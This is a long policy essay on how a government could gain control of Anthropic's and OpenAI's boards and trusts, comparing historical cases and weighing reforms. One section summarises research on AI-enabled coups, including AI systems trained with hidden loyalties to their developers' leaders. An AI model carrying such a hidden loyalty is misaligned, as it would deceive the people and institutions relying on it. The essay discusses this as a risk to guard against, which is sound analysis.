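The count below assumes that Anthropic's board has seven seats, that OpenAI Group's board has only the nine directors it shares with the Foundation, and that each body decides by simple majority.

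Four of Anthropic's seven directors could accept a government's terms within days. But the Trust fills four of the seven seats, so any four directors include at least one whom the trustees can remove. If the trustees disagreed with the decision, they could replace that director, and the new majority could reverse it. The government would therefore need the trustees' support as well to keep control.

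Three trustees would be enough to control the Trust, whether it has four members or five. They could remove the Class T directors immediately, but would then have to find four replacements. Anthropic took a year to choose its first five trustees, but a government that already had candidates could fill the four board seats within weeks.

A government could also wait for vacancies. Four of the five founding trustees left between September 2023 and July 2026. At that pace, three seats would open in about two years. The remaining trustees would still choose each successor, so the government would need to persuade them or put forward candidates whose loyalties the trustees misjudged.

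Winning over the founders would give the government almost as much control. Any four of them can direct the Class F share and fill the three seats outside the Trust's control. The government would then need only one of the Trust's directors. If Daniela Amodei holds one of the Trust's seats, as Kingston thinks likely, winning over four founders including her might be enough until the trustees replaced her.

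Dividing the founders would be less useful to a government. If they cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the split among Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Public investors would then decide who filled those three seats.

If the government persuaded five of the nine directors of OpenAI's company, they could win a vote on a contract. The other four, together with Kolter and Christiano, would be six of the Foundation's eleven directors, enough to replace those five. But if the government also persuaded one of these six, its supporters would have the Foundation majority and could keep control of the company for as long as they stayed united.

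They could also change who sits on the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promised to tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't mention changes in membership.

| Aim | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Win one board vote | Four of seven directors; days | Five of nine company directors; days |
| Control the board by persuasion | Three trustees, plus four new directors if the current ones resist; weeks or months | Six of eleven Foundation directors; days or weeks |
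| Control the board through vacancies | Three trustee seats; about two years at the recent pace | Six Foundation seats; probably several years |
| Control the board by buying ordinary shares | Impossible while the Trust keeps its Class T stock | Impossible while the Foundation keeps its Class N stock |

These times assume that nobody outside objects. Staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and shareholders or state officials could go to court, but they would first have to know what was happening. As a listed company, Anthropic must generally tell investors within four business days when a director leaves or joins, but it isn't clear that this rule covers trustees. If the government persuaded the people already in place instead of replacing them, there might be no change to announce.

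## How have foundation-owned and trustee-run institutions fared under government pressure?

Foundations, trusts and boards that pick their own successors ran newspapers, universities and manufacturers long before they ran AI developers. The Guardian and Harvard kept control of their affairs under government pressure, while the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet lost its board and its editor. In Hungary and Nazi Germany, ruling parties controlled foundations from the inside. These well-known cases aren't a fair sample, because institutions that gave way quietly left little record.

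### The Guardian and the Snowden files

The Scott Trust owns the Guardian, a British newspaper, and exists to protect the paper's finances and editorial independence in perpetuity. The Scott Trust (2026) calls this ownership a "structural guarantee of independence, not just a claim". Its directors choose their own successors (The Scott Trust, 2025). At least 75% of the directors must approve a new chair, the sale of a significant part of the Guardian or a material change to its business model. They appoint the editor and can remove her, but she makes the editorial decisions.

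Alan Rusbridger was the editor in 2013. He also sat on the Scott Trust's board, whose outside members came from academia, the law and the media, according to 2008 evidence in the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Communications Minutes of Evidence*.

In June 2013 the Guardian began publishing articles based on files that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. CJR's *Guardian bombshells in an escalating battle against journalism* (2013) recounts that a senior official who claimed to speak for the prime minister met the paper's editor, Alan Rusbridger, twice and demanded that he return or destroy the material. Poynter's *Watch The Guardian destroy hard drives with Snowden files* (2014) quotes a warning from the cabinet secretary, Jeremy Heywood: "We can do this nicely or we can go to law."

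Rusbridger refused to hand over the files. But he agreed to destroy the copies in London because legal action could have stopped the Guardian's reporting on the files, according to The Irish Times' *Guardian reveals how it destroyed NSA, GCHQ files*. On 20 July, Guardian staff broke up the computers with angle grinders and drills while two experts from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, watched.

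DW's *Muzzling the press* reports that other copies remained in Brazil and the United States. Rusbridger had already told the official that the Guardian did not have to report from London, according to The Register (2013). The paper's New York office continued reporting, and in 2014 its US operation shared the Pulitzer Prize for public service with the Washington Post.

Because the Scott Trust owned the Guardian, no proprietor with other businesses to protect could tell Rusbridger to drop the story. But the trust couldn't stop officials from threatening to take him to court. He got around that threat by moving the work to the United States, where judges almost never forbid publication in advance. The Washington Post, which had a conventional owner, also published from Snowden's files, though it was outside the British government's jurisdiction. Calling the Scott Trust's protection a "structural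 guarantee" therefore overstates it.

An AI developer would find it much harder to move abroad. It could copy a model's weights, but it would also need a very large data centre in the new country, and perhaps an export licence from the government that was pressuring it.

### Harvard's refusal

Harvard's main governing board, the Corporation, has 13 members, including the university's president. They choose their own successors, subject to the approval of a second board that graduates elect, and no public official has a vote.

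In April 2025 a federal task force on antisemitism demanded changes to Harvard's governance, admissions, teaching and handling of protests. Harvard refused on 14 April, and the Trump administration froze more than $2.2 billion in grants within hours. The administration also threatened Harvard's tax exemption and later tried to stop the university from hosting foreign students.

Harvard sued, and in September 2025 District Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts to its research funding were illegal retaliation. The government had cited Harvard's slow response to antisemitism, but she found that the affected research had little connection to discrimination against Jews. She restored more than $2.6 billion in funding, and payments have resumed, according to KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026).

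The government could still win on appeal without showing that the cuts were lawful. At a hearing on 5 October 2026, its lawyer, Michael Velchik, argued that the case was a contract dispute that belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. "There's no First Amendment right to money," he said, as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that the university's retaliation claims did not really depend on the contracts.

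One of the three appeal judges, Sandra Lynch, was openly sceptical of the government. "There was no investigation," she told Velchik, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts*. Another, Joshua Dunlap, pressed Clement on whether Harvard could make its claims without a contract. The judges had apparently not ruled by 20 November, when The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) discussed the case. Four days earlier the Supreme Court had declined to review an order that protects other grant recipients who brought free speech claims, so the order remains in place. That is encouraging for Harvard, but the Court's refusal sets no precedent.

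Winning in court did not end the pressure on Harvard. The Justice Department sued the university in February 2026 for data on individual applicants. A judge dismissed the case on 2 November because the department had skipped steps the law requires, but it can sue again, according to Harvard Magazine's *Judge Dismisses Case Demanding Harvard Admissions Data*. Another judge had thrown out a suit over the treatment of Jewish and Israeli students in August, and Trump had demanded $1 billion from the university, according to The New Republic's *Harvard Wins Against Trump’s Extreme Lawsuit Over Admissions Data*. In October the administration announced an investigation into possible visa fraud at Harvard.

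In 2025 Congress also raised the tax on the richest universities' investment income from 1.4% to as much as 8%, which is much harder for Harvard to challenge. Harvard made a small operating surplus in its latest financial year, but Harvard Magazine reports that the university's losses from the tax and reduced federal research support were far larger.

Because the Harvard Corporation's members choose their successors, the administration couldn't replace them with people who would settle, but the members still had to be willing to refuse. Columbia University's trustees also largely choose their own successors, yet in July 2025 Columbia agreed to pay the government more than $220 million and change some of its policies. Harvard could better afford a long dispute because it had an endowment of more than $50 billion, although donors have restricted how it can spend most of that money.

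Harvard's experience is the closest parallel to Anthropic's. Each persuaded a district judge that the government had punished its speech, and in both disputes the government's best argument was that the case was really about a contract. Harvard had much more government money at stake, because federal research grants provided about 11% of its revenue before the freeze. But unlike Anthropic, Harvard doesn't have to keep raising money from investors or convince a court that the military can trust its product.

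### How a lawsuit changed Cumhuriyet's board

Cumhuriyet, one of Turkey's oldest newspapers, belongs to a nonprofit foundation, which is unusual in a country where companies run most of the media, according to Index on Censorship. The foundation's board elects its own members. Alev Coşkun, a former politician, lost his seat in the 2013 election. He and two other former board members then asked the courts to void the vote, The Globe Post reports.

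Under the new board, the paper often criticized President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and police began arresting its executives and journalists in October 2016. According to Cumhuriyet, prosecutors used the board dispute to build their case, claiming that the winners had captured the foundation by fraud and changed the paper's editorial policy. It also reported that the state agency that supervises foundations at first accepted the paper's position on the election, but changed its mind after someone petitioned the president's office. Cumhuriyet was a party to the dispute, so its account needs some caution, but Bianet's *EU Rapporteur Piri on Cumhuriyet* (2018) confirms that Coşkun was a prosecution witness.

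On 25 April 2018 a court convicted the foundation's chair, Orhan Erinç, the editor, Murat Sabuncu, and others on terrorism charges. CPJ, a press freedom group, lists sentences of seven and a half years for Sabuncu and more than six for Erinç. They remained free while they appealed.

They lost their positions at the paper a few months later as a result of the civil case. Turkey's Court of Cassation, its highest court for such disputes, ruled that the 2013 board meeting was invalid. The earlier board members met again on 7 September 2018 and elected Coşkun as chair, and Aykut Küçükkaya replaced Sabuncu as editor, according to Expression Interrupted, which follows press freedom cases in Turkey. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso reports that another 26 journalists resigned and the new management dismissed several more.

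People disagree about how much of this was the government's doing. Kati Piri, who monitored Turkey for the European Parliament, said that ultra-nationalists aligned with Erdoğan had taken over the paper. Others saw an old quarrel between liberals and supporters of the secular nationalism of Kemal Atatürk, modern Turkey's founder. These explanations could both be true, since Coşkun had his own reasons to sue and the prosecutors helped his side by treating the people who had defeated him as criminals. The Court of Cassation overturned most of the convictions in September 2019, according to The new Turkey (2020), but that did not restore the old board.

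Foundation ownership did mean that nobody could buy Cumhuriyet, which blocked a common way of taking control of a newspaper. The businessman Aydın Doğan had faced enormous tax fines after his newspapers criticised the government, and in 2018 he sold them to a group friendly to Erdoğan. Control of Cumhuriyet depended instead on who had validly joined the board.

Anthropic and OpenAI could face similar lawsuits. Delaware law lets a stockholder or director ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether a director's election was valid. Anthropic's long-standing stockholders also have the right to enforce the Trust's agreement, and they might use it to challenge how the trustees chose a new trustee. Delaware's judges are far more independent than Turkey's, so a government would gain little from such a lawsuit unless the trustees or directors had broken their own rules.

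### Hungary's party-controlled foundations

In November 2018, business owners close to Fidesz, the party of Hungary's prime minister Viktor Orbán, gave hundreds of news outlets to a new foundation in a single afternoon. The Central European Press and Media Foundation, known as KESMA, ended up with nearly 500 outlets, including every regional newspaper. An Orbán ally ran it, and its board included current and former Fidesz members, according to PYMNTS.

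Orbán's government exempted the merger from competition law on 5 December 2018 by declaring it to be of "national strategic importance". The Hungarian government's *Saving printed media is in the public interest* defended the decision partly on the grounds that the foundation was not seeking a profit. The competition authority, GVH, reports that a Budapest court confirmed in December 2019 that the authority had no power to examine the merger.

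Hungary's Constitutional Court upheld the exemption in June 2020 (Index, *Hungarian Constitutional Court approves exempting pro-government media from antitrust regulation*, 2020). According to the law journal Osservatorio sulle fonti, the court held that courts could review such a declaration only to a limited extent and that the petitioners had not proved serious harm to media pluralism.

Orbán's government also handed most of Hungary's state universities to foundations, largely by 2021. The foundations' first trustees were typically politicians or business people with political ties, appointed for life. The trustees took over decisions that the universities' senates had made, including the choice of rector, the budget and the internal rules. Fidesz had amended the constitution so that only a two-thirds majority in parliament could change the law governing these foundations. In December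 2022 the European Union barred the universities from new funding under its student exchange and research programmes because of concerns about conflicts of interest on the boards.

These foundations could have kept Orbán's allies in charge long after he lost an election. But on 12 April 2026 the opposition party Tisza won a two-thirds majority, enough to rewrite the rules. Népszava's *Itt a vége, az MCC mellett két hét múlva felszámolják Áder, Schmidt* reports that the new government set 31 July as the end date for 16 foundations that did not run universities. The university foundations will close on 1 August 2027, and hirado.hu's *Rekordgyorsasággal nyitná újra a magyar felsőoktatás európai kapuit Lannert Judit minisztériuma* (2026) reports that the state will succeed them. The State Audit Office estimates that assets worth about 3 trillion forints (roughly €8 billion) could return to the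 state.

Czinkóczi (2026) reports in *Elszámolási biztos veszi leltárba a kekvák vagyonát* that the new government promises to give the universities back their lost powers. Until the university foundations close, however, ministers exercise the founder's rights over them. Senates help select temporary trustees, but the education ministry makes the final decision. In late June parliament also ended the terms of the people overseeing public service media, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. These changes may well make the institutions more independent, but a government with worse intentions could use the same powers to take over a board that was already independent.

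KESMA was weaker than the university foundations because many of its outlets depended on state advertising. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, said he would stop most of that spending and review how KESMA was created, according to The Straits Times' *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026). taz's *Pressefreiheit in Ungarn* predicted that much of the group would collapse without the money.

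Hungary's foundations were on the government's side from the start, so they are a poor guide to how Anthropic or OpenAI would respond to a demand they disliked, but a better guide to what could happen after a government gains control of an institution. If an administration won over most of Anthropic's trustees, those trustees could keep choosing like-minded successors long after the administration left office. Hungary's parliament could abolish the university foundations because they held state property under a special law. Anthropic's Trust is private, so a later US government would find it harder to remove captured trustees.

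### A state commissioner at Carl Zeiss

The state had a role in governing the Carl Zeiss Foundation in Jena, Germany, from the beginning. The physicist Ernst Abbe created the foundation in 1889 and soon made it the owner of the Zeiss optics company. His 1896 statute required the company to appoint people without regard to their ancestry, religion or politics. But the state ministry responsible for the University of Jena, rather than an independent board of trustees, administered the foundation and appointed a commissioner to supervise its businesses.

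The Nazi party led Thuringia's government from August 1932, so it controlled this ministry before Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Abbe's statute already let the state choose the commissioner, so the party could do so without rewriting it. Abbe's rule against discrimination offered little protection once the officials responsible for upholding it answered to a party whose policy was discrimination.

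No official has a comparable position at Anthropic or OpenAI. A golden share like the one at US Steel would create such a position, and every later administration would inherit it.

### What made the difference

The table compares these institutions with the two AI developers.

| Institution | What the courts did | Income | Who outside could change the governing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Never ruled; the threat of a British court order was enough | Mostly private, with an endowment | Parliament, by a new law |
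| Harvard | Ruled for the university; appeal pending | Fees, gifts and an endowment, as well as federal grants | Massachusetts, within constitutional limits |
| Cumhuriyet | Voided the board election | Mostly private | A court |
| KESMA | Upheld the government's exemption | Heavily dependent on state advertising | Parliament |
| Hungarian universities | Did not stop the transfer to foundations | State money and tuition fees | Two-thirds of parliament |
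| Carl Zeiss | Offered no real check under Nazi rule | Sales, including to the military | A state ministry |
| Anthropic | Ruled once for the company and once for the Pentagon | Almost entirely private customers and investors | A large enough majority of stockholders, or Delaware's legislature |
| OpenAI | Have not tested its structure against a federal demand | Mostly private customers and investors | A judge, if directors broke the law, or Delaware's legislature |

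Independent courts seem to have mattered most. Judge Burroughs ruled less than five months after the freeze, soon enough for Harvard to recover most of what it had lost. Turkey's courts eventually helped the people who wanted Cumhuriyet's board replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI can also go to independent courts, but judges defer to the government more on national security than on medical research, as the D.C. Circuit did in September. A gag order would also make it harder for the companies to win public support, as Yahoo found.

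An institution with its own money can afford to wait for a court to rule. The Scott Trust has a separate endowment that can cover the Guardian's losses, and Harvard could borrow against its wealth. The bodies that control the AI developers have no comparable reserve. Anthropic's Trust has no economic stake in the company, and the OpenAI Foundation's shares in OpenAI would lose value during a dispute with the government, when the foundation would most need the money.

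Legislatures can also try to change who governs a private institution. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature increased the number of trustees at Dartmouth College from 12 to 21 and let the governor and his council appoint the new ones. The old trustees sued, and in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) the Supreme Court ruled that the college's charter was a contract the state could not rewrite. The ruling is one reason American private universities have been able to keep their own boards for so long.

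The ruling gives Anthropic and OpenAI less protection than it gave Dartmouth. Justice Joseph Story wrote in a separate opinion that a state could reserve the right to amend a charter when granting it, and Delaware's corporation law reserves that right. Delaware's legislature could therefore probably change how companies choose their directors, even for existing companies. It has a strong reason to be careful, because the state earns a large part of its revenue from companies that could move elsewhere. But it can act quickly. In March 2025, after several prominent companies had left or threatened to leave, it changed its rules on deals with controlling shareholders about five weeks after legislators introduced the bill.

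## What would strengthen these structures, and should they be able to refuse an elected government?

Most proposals for strengthening Anthropic's and OpenAI's structures would make it easier for trustees or foundation directors to refuse a government. That is an improvement only if they should have that power. Nobody elected them, and Pentagon officials argued in 2026 that a company should not decide which lawful uses an elected government may make of a tool.

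### The case for letting elected officials decide

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, made this argument to reporters in February. "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He thought it undemocratic for one company to add its own policies. He did want AI to have guardrails suited to military work.

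Michael's argument assumes that existing rules are good enough. He cited US surveillance laws and the Pentagon's own regulations on autonomy. An official quoted in Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* said that the Pentagon must follow US law regardless of a supplier's policy. If the existing rules are good enough, a supplier's limits add no protection against unlawful uses and only block uses that elected officials have chosen to allow.

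The argument also relies on the assumption that limits set in advance are dangerous in combat. The Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) says that AI-enabled strike systems in Ukraine engage targets at three to four times the usual rate, sometimes without meaningful human oversight. It also says that the Pentagon wants the flexibility to fight battles it cannot foresee.

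Michael more specifically feared that a guardrail or a refusal might leave troops at risk in the next operation like the US capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. He recalled this fear on a podcast, Fortune (2026) reported. After the capture, Anthropic had asked its partner Palantir, a military software company, whether Claude had played a part. Anthropic called the question routine.

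The dispute was about whether a company may decline, before it signs anything, to supply its product for certain uses. Michael wrote on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the US military himself, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but Amodei had publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

### Four replies

The simplest reply is that a seller can turn down a sale. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that technology contracts often restrict how customers use a product, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The Pentagon did that, so Anthropic's refusal did not overrule anyone's policy. This reply would be much weaker if every leading developer refused the same use, because a few companies would then have decided the matter for the whole country. Congress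 could still require them by law to supply the technology.

Free speech is a narrower defence. A government may not punish a company for criticising it. Judge Lin found that this had happened, but the D.C. Circuit saw only a response to the company's refusal of a contract term. Even on Lin's view, the government may stop buying from the company. The First Amendment therefore gives a developer more protection for explaining its refusal than for refusing.

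Michael's claim that existing law is enough is the weakest part of his argument. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. But in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought location data from commercial brokers and did not think the ruling required a warrant to do so. In 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. An AI model could make purchased data far more revealing by combining it across millions of people.

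The rules on autonomous weapons are no firmer. The main one is a Pentagon directive, which the secretary can rewrite without asking Congress. Hegseth's requirement of "any lawful use" was also a departmental order. Chatham House observes that governments and companies are settling these questions in contract negotiations when legislatures should decide them, a criticism that applies to both sides of the dispute.

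Michael could answer that declining to ban something is also a democratic decision by Congress. This is a fair point against a company that tries to stop the government from buying the data at all, but it doesn't show that any particular company has to help analyse it.

The last reply is that governments sometimes break the law. From 2006 a secret court approved orders that made phone companies hand over Americans' call records in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the statute did not authorise this. The government had treated the programme as lawful for nine years. A contract that permits "all lawful purposes" relies on the same kind of internal legal advice, which the supplier may never see.

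These replies justify a company in declining a contract demand, but not in seeking to approve individual military operations or in defying a valid statute. A company also has a stronger obligation to obey a demand made in a public law that courts can review than one an official has simply written into a contract.

### Protection for insiders

A company that can resist the state may also be harder for the state to police. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Advanced AI could make that cooperation unnecessary.

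They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty to themselves into systems that an army then buys and trusts. Or a few people, in a government or a company, could have exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

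A developer's power to refuse helps mainly against military AI that follows a president's orders without checking whether they are lawful, because the developer could decline to supply it. Refusal does nothing about hidden loyalties, because the company's own leaders would be responsible for them. The power to refuse could make exclusive access worse if the company used it to keep inspectors out.

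Four of Anthropic's seven founders can direct 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. This makes the founders who run the company harder to remove, though any access to a model or ability to change its training would come from their jobs, not the vote. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it would issue the founders' share immediately before completing the November offering, so they did not have it when Amodei refused the Pentagon.

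The Trust is also a weaker check on the founders than its right to elect a majority suggests. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three of the seven directors outright. It nominates a fourth, but that person can't join or leave without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. So the trustees can replace only three directors on their own, one short of a majority.

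An empty fourth seat might favour management. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reported that the charter in force before the offering let the chief executive break a tied board vote. If this rule survived the offering and the board split three to three, Amodei would decide.

According to Reuters, Anthropic defends the founders' vote by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of these founders, and there is no evidence that any of them has sought political power. But the argument depends on outsiders trusting particular people. Nossel, in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, warns against relying on individual executives as a last line of defence. Her example is Google, which promised not to do evil and was later caught secretly trying to accommodate Chinese censors.

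Davidson and his co-authors want developers to adopt rules against misuse that bind their own leaders, test models for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several outside parties. They want governments to supervise developers more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would also reduce Michael's worry that one company could refuse in the middle of an operation.

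Their proposals suggest judging reforms of mission control by which government demands they help a company refuse. A reform that helps a company refuse to let a government use its model for surveillance should not also help it refuse a government inspection of the model for hidden loyalties.

### Publishing the rules and the demands

Anthropic could publish the Trust Agreement. According to loops, the agreement was still private on 7 October 2026, and the Trust did not have to make any public filings. The charter then in force gave shareholders no way to override the Trust without its consent, so loops inferred that any such power must be in the agreement.

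Publishing the Trust's rules would let outsiders see how large a vote it takes to change the Trust and whether a trustee can lose their seat mid-term. Investors, employees and journalists could then tell when someone was breaking those rules. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, published the rules of the trust that funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts.

A federal investigator could probably subpoena an unpublished agreement, so secrecy mainly keeps the public from knowing the rules. The main objection to publishing the agreement, that it would show an official exactly whom to persuade, is therefore not very convincing.

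Companies could also disclose the demands governments make of them, where the law allows. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish figures on government requests for users' data, as Google has done since 2010, but these figures leave out pressure to change a contract or retrain a model. Anthropic could report such pressure in its public benefit reports, which it has promised to publish annually. The first, *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), ends with a commentary from the Trust. In later reports, the trustees could use this commentary to say whether any government had asked the company to drop a limit, and whether anyone had told them at the time.

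Disclosure can bring a company allies, as it did for Anthropic in February, but it can also provoke an administration that might have compromised in private. It fails for national security orders, because since 2015 federal law has let companies report them only in broad numerical ranges. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected Twitter's claim that it had a right to publish exact numbers.

### Deciding in advance what to refuse

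A company could state in its charter which uses it refuses. Anthropic's charter states only a general purpose. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could defend or reject almost any military contract under either wording.

A specific ban in the charter would give them less discretion. Under Delaware law, a contract that breaks such a ban is not automatically void, but a stockholder can ask a judge to stop the company from carrying it out. The ban would also be harder to drop than an ordinary policy, because removing it would require a shareholder vote. Google needed no such vote in February 2025 when it removed its 2018 promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. At Anthropic,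 the founders could carry the shareholder vote by themselves, so the ban would need its own rule requiring the trustees' consent to any amendment.

Such a ban is hard to write well. The Internet Governance Project calls Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" technically imprecise. Michael gave the example of a swarm of drones approaching a base too fast for people to react. A ban on autonomous weapons might cover the system that shoots the drones down, though few people would object to that system. If the directors loosened the wording to allow it, they might also allow weapons they had meant to forbid.

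No leading AI developer has publicly adopted a charter ban of this kind. The closest is OpenAI's Charter, in which the company promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a ban would carry a risk because the government could cite it as permanent proof that the company might restrict a product the military relies on.

Another approach is to require the trustees or a committee to consent before the company signs a sensitive government contract. The trustees can now influence a contract only by replacing directors, and a veto would give them a direct say. The veto should cover only the terms of the contract. A Pentagon official told Semafor that "You can't lead tactical ops by exception", and he was right that an army can't ask a trustee for permission during a battle.

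OpenAI already has part of this, because its Safety and Security Committee has the right to approve safety and security decisions. Such a veto is worth little if the people who hold it depend on the company for information or have business reasons to please it. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the contract that creates this right and the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. It also asks whether the nonprofit has its own lawyers and how much staff and money the committee gets. Two directors who joined both OpenAI boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

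Ben & Jerry's shows how an owner can bypass a mission board. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board responsible for the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and several US states sold Unilever investments in response. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling in the territories. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to suspend the sale, and the two sides later settled. An AI developer could similarly move a contract to a subsidiary or license its model to a defence company, so a consent rule would have to cover transfers and licences too.

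A veto also makes its holders a more attractive target for government pressure. Three compliant trustees could already help a government a lot by choosing directors, and with a veto they could also let through any contract it wanted.

### Protecting the people who refuse

The Trust could name successors in advance, so that a replacement takes over automatically if a trustee is forced out or suddenly resigns. This would stop a government from creating vacancies and then suggesting people to fill them. Delaware lets companies do something similar through emergency bylaws, which can list people who become directors if an attack or another disaster leaves too few to hold a board meeting.

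This reform's weakness is that a government would have little need to remove trustees it could persuade. The list might also become outdated, or entrench the views of whoever wrote it. Trustees could reduce both problems by renewing the list each year, when they vote on their own seats, and giving a sealed copy to the administrative trustee.

Anthropic doesn't need a litigation reserve to pay its own lawyers. It had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to thezvi. The trustees have no such money, and a modest fund would let them hire their own lawyers if the company's management wanted to give in to government pressure. They probably couldn't use it to sue the government over a contract, because courts usually hear such claims only from the party that was harmed, which would be the company.

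In 2019, Meta put $130 million into a trust to pay for its Oversight Board's work, so that the board would not depend on the company's continuing goodwill. No AI developer has announced a similar reserve for disputes with governments. The main objection to such a reserve is that it could pay legal costs but could not replace lost customers. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue, more than any plausible fund could cover.

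A last group of proposals would limit the appointment of recent officials. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former Harvard dean, joined the Trust in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. He appears to be its fifth member, and three of the other four have held senior public posts. A rule might require five years between a senior federal job and a seat on the Trust or either company's board. It would have kept Paul Nakasone off OpenAI's board for several years, but it would not have affected Ben Bernanke, who left the Federal Reserve in 2014, or Chris Liddell, who joined Anthropic's board just over five years after leaving the White House.

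Congress uses a similar rule in the opposite direction, to keep the military under civilian control. Former officers must wait several years before they can become secretary of defense, although Congress has waived this requirement three times. For an AI developer, a ban on leaving for a government job might matter more, because trustees who hope for an appointment have a reason to please the administration. Either rule would deprive the companies of people who understand how governments work and are most likely to notice when an official is bluffing.

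### Which reforms help against which demands

The table sets out how much each reform would help, assuming that the people who hold the power want to refuse.

| Reform | Against a contract demand | Against a binding order | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the trust agreement | A little: shows who could overturn a refusal | None | Meta's Oversight Board trust |
| Write refused uses into the charter | A lot, if the ban is hard to amend | A little: evidence of the company's normal terms | None at a leading AI developer |
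| Require consent for sensitive contracts | A lot | Little: cannot block the order | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, in part |
| Disclose government demands | Some: attracts allies, but may provoke retaliation | Some, unless the order is secret | Reports on requests for users' data |
| Name automatic successors | Some, if a government forces people out | A little: keeps trustees in place who support a court challenge | Delaware's emergency bylaws |
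| Reserve funds for litigation | A little: pays for independent advice | Some, for a company short of cash | Meta's trust, for a different purpose |
| Limit recent officials | Some: reduces divided loyalties | None | The waiting period for defence secretaries |

None of these reforms lets a company disobey a valid order. At most, they can help it find out sooner whether an order is valid. A charter ban might also be useful evidence of the company's "regularly established terms of sale" in a dispute under the Defense Production Act.

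### A secret request for a surveillance tool

Suppose an intelligence agency wants a version of a model that matches names to location data bought from brokers and flags people who keep attending the same meetings. The agency's lawyers say this is lawful, and they are right. The project is classified, so the company may not discuss it with anyone who lacks a clearance.

If the agency asks for this as a customer, the company may decline. The danger is that a few executives with security clearances accept and nobody else finds out. A charter ban on mass surveillance of Americans would give those executives a reason to hesitate, but the company couldn't disclose the request, and stockholders couldn't sue over a contract they had never heard of. Publishing the trust agreement wouldn't help. Automatic successors wouldn't either, because the agency would have no reason to remove anyone.

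A consent rule would help most, because it would require executives to show the contract to someone outside management. But that person would need a security clearance, and the government decides who gets one. Former officials are the most likely to have one already, so a strict limit on recent officials could leave nobody able to read the contract. Such a limit would exclude people like Nakasone, who could judge what the tool would do.

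The companies could partly solve this by having at least two trustees or committee members obtain clearances before any dispute begins, one of them with no background in intelligence. They could also refuse by default to sign any contract that no cleared trustee or committee member can review. An agency that denied clearances to everyone but its allies would then risk losing the contract. It could still approve only people it expected to agree, so the rule would only reduce the problem.

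Suppose instead that the agency has a binding order under a statute that covers the tool. The consent rule no longer matters, because the order doesn't require the company's consent. The company could challenge the order in a closed court, and any trustees with security clearance could urge it to continue. But in this example the order is lawful, so the company would lose, as Yahoo did. Its engineers could resign, though they might not be allowed to say why, and the company would have to find others to build the tool.
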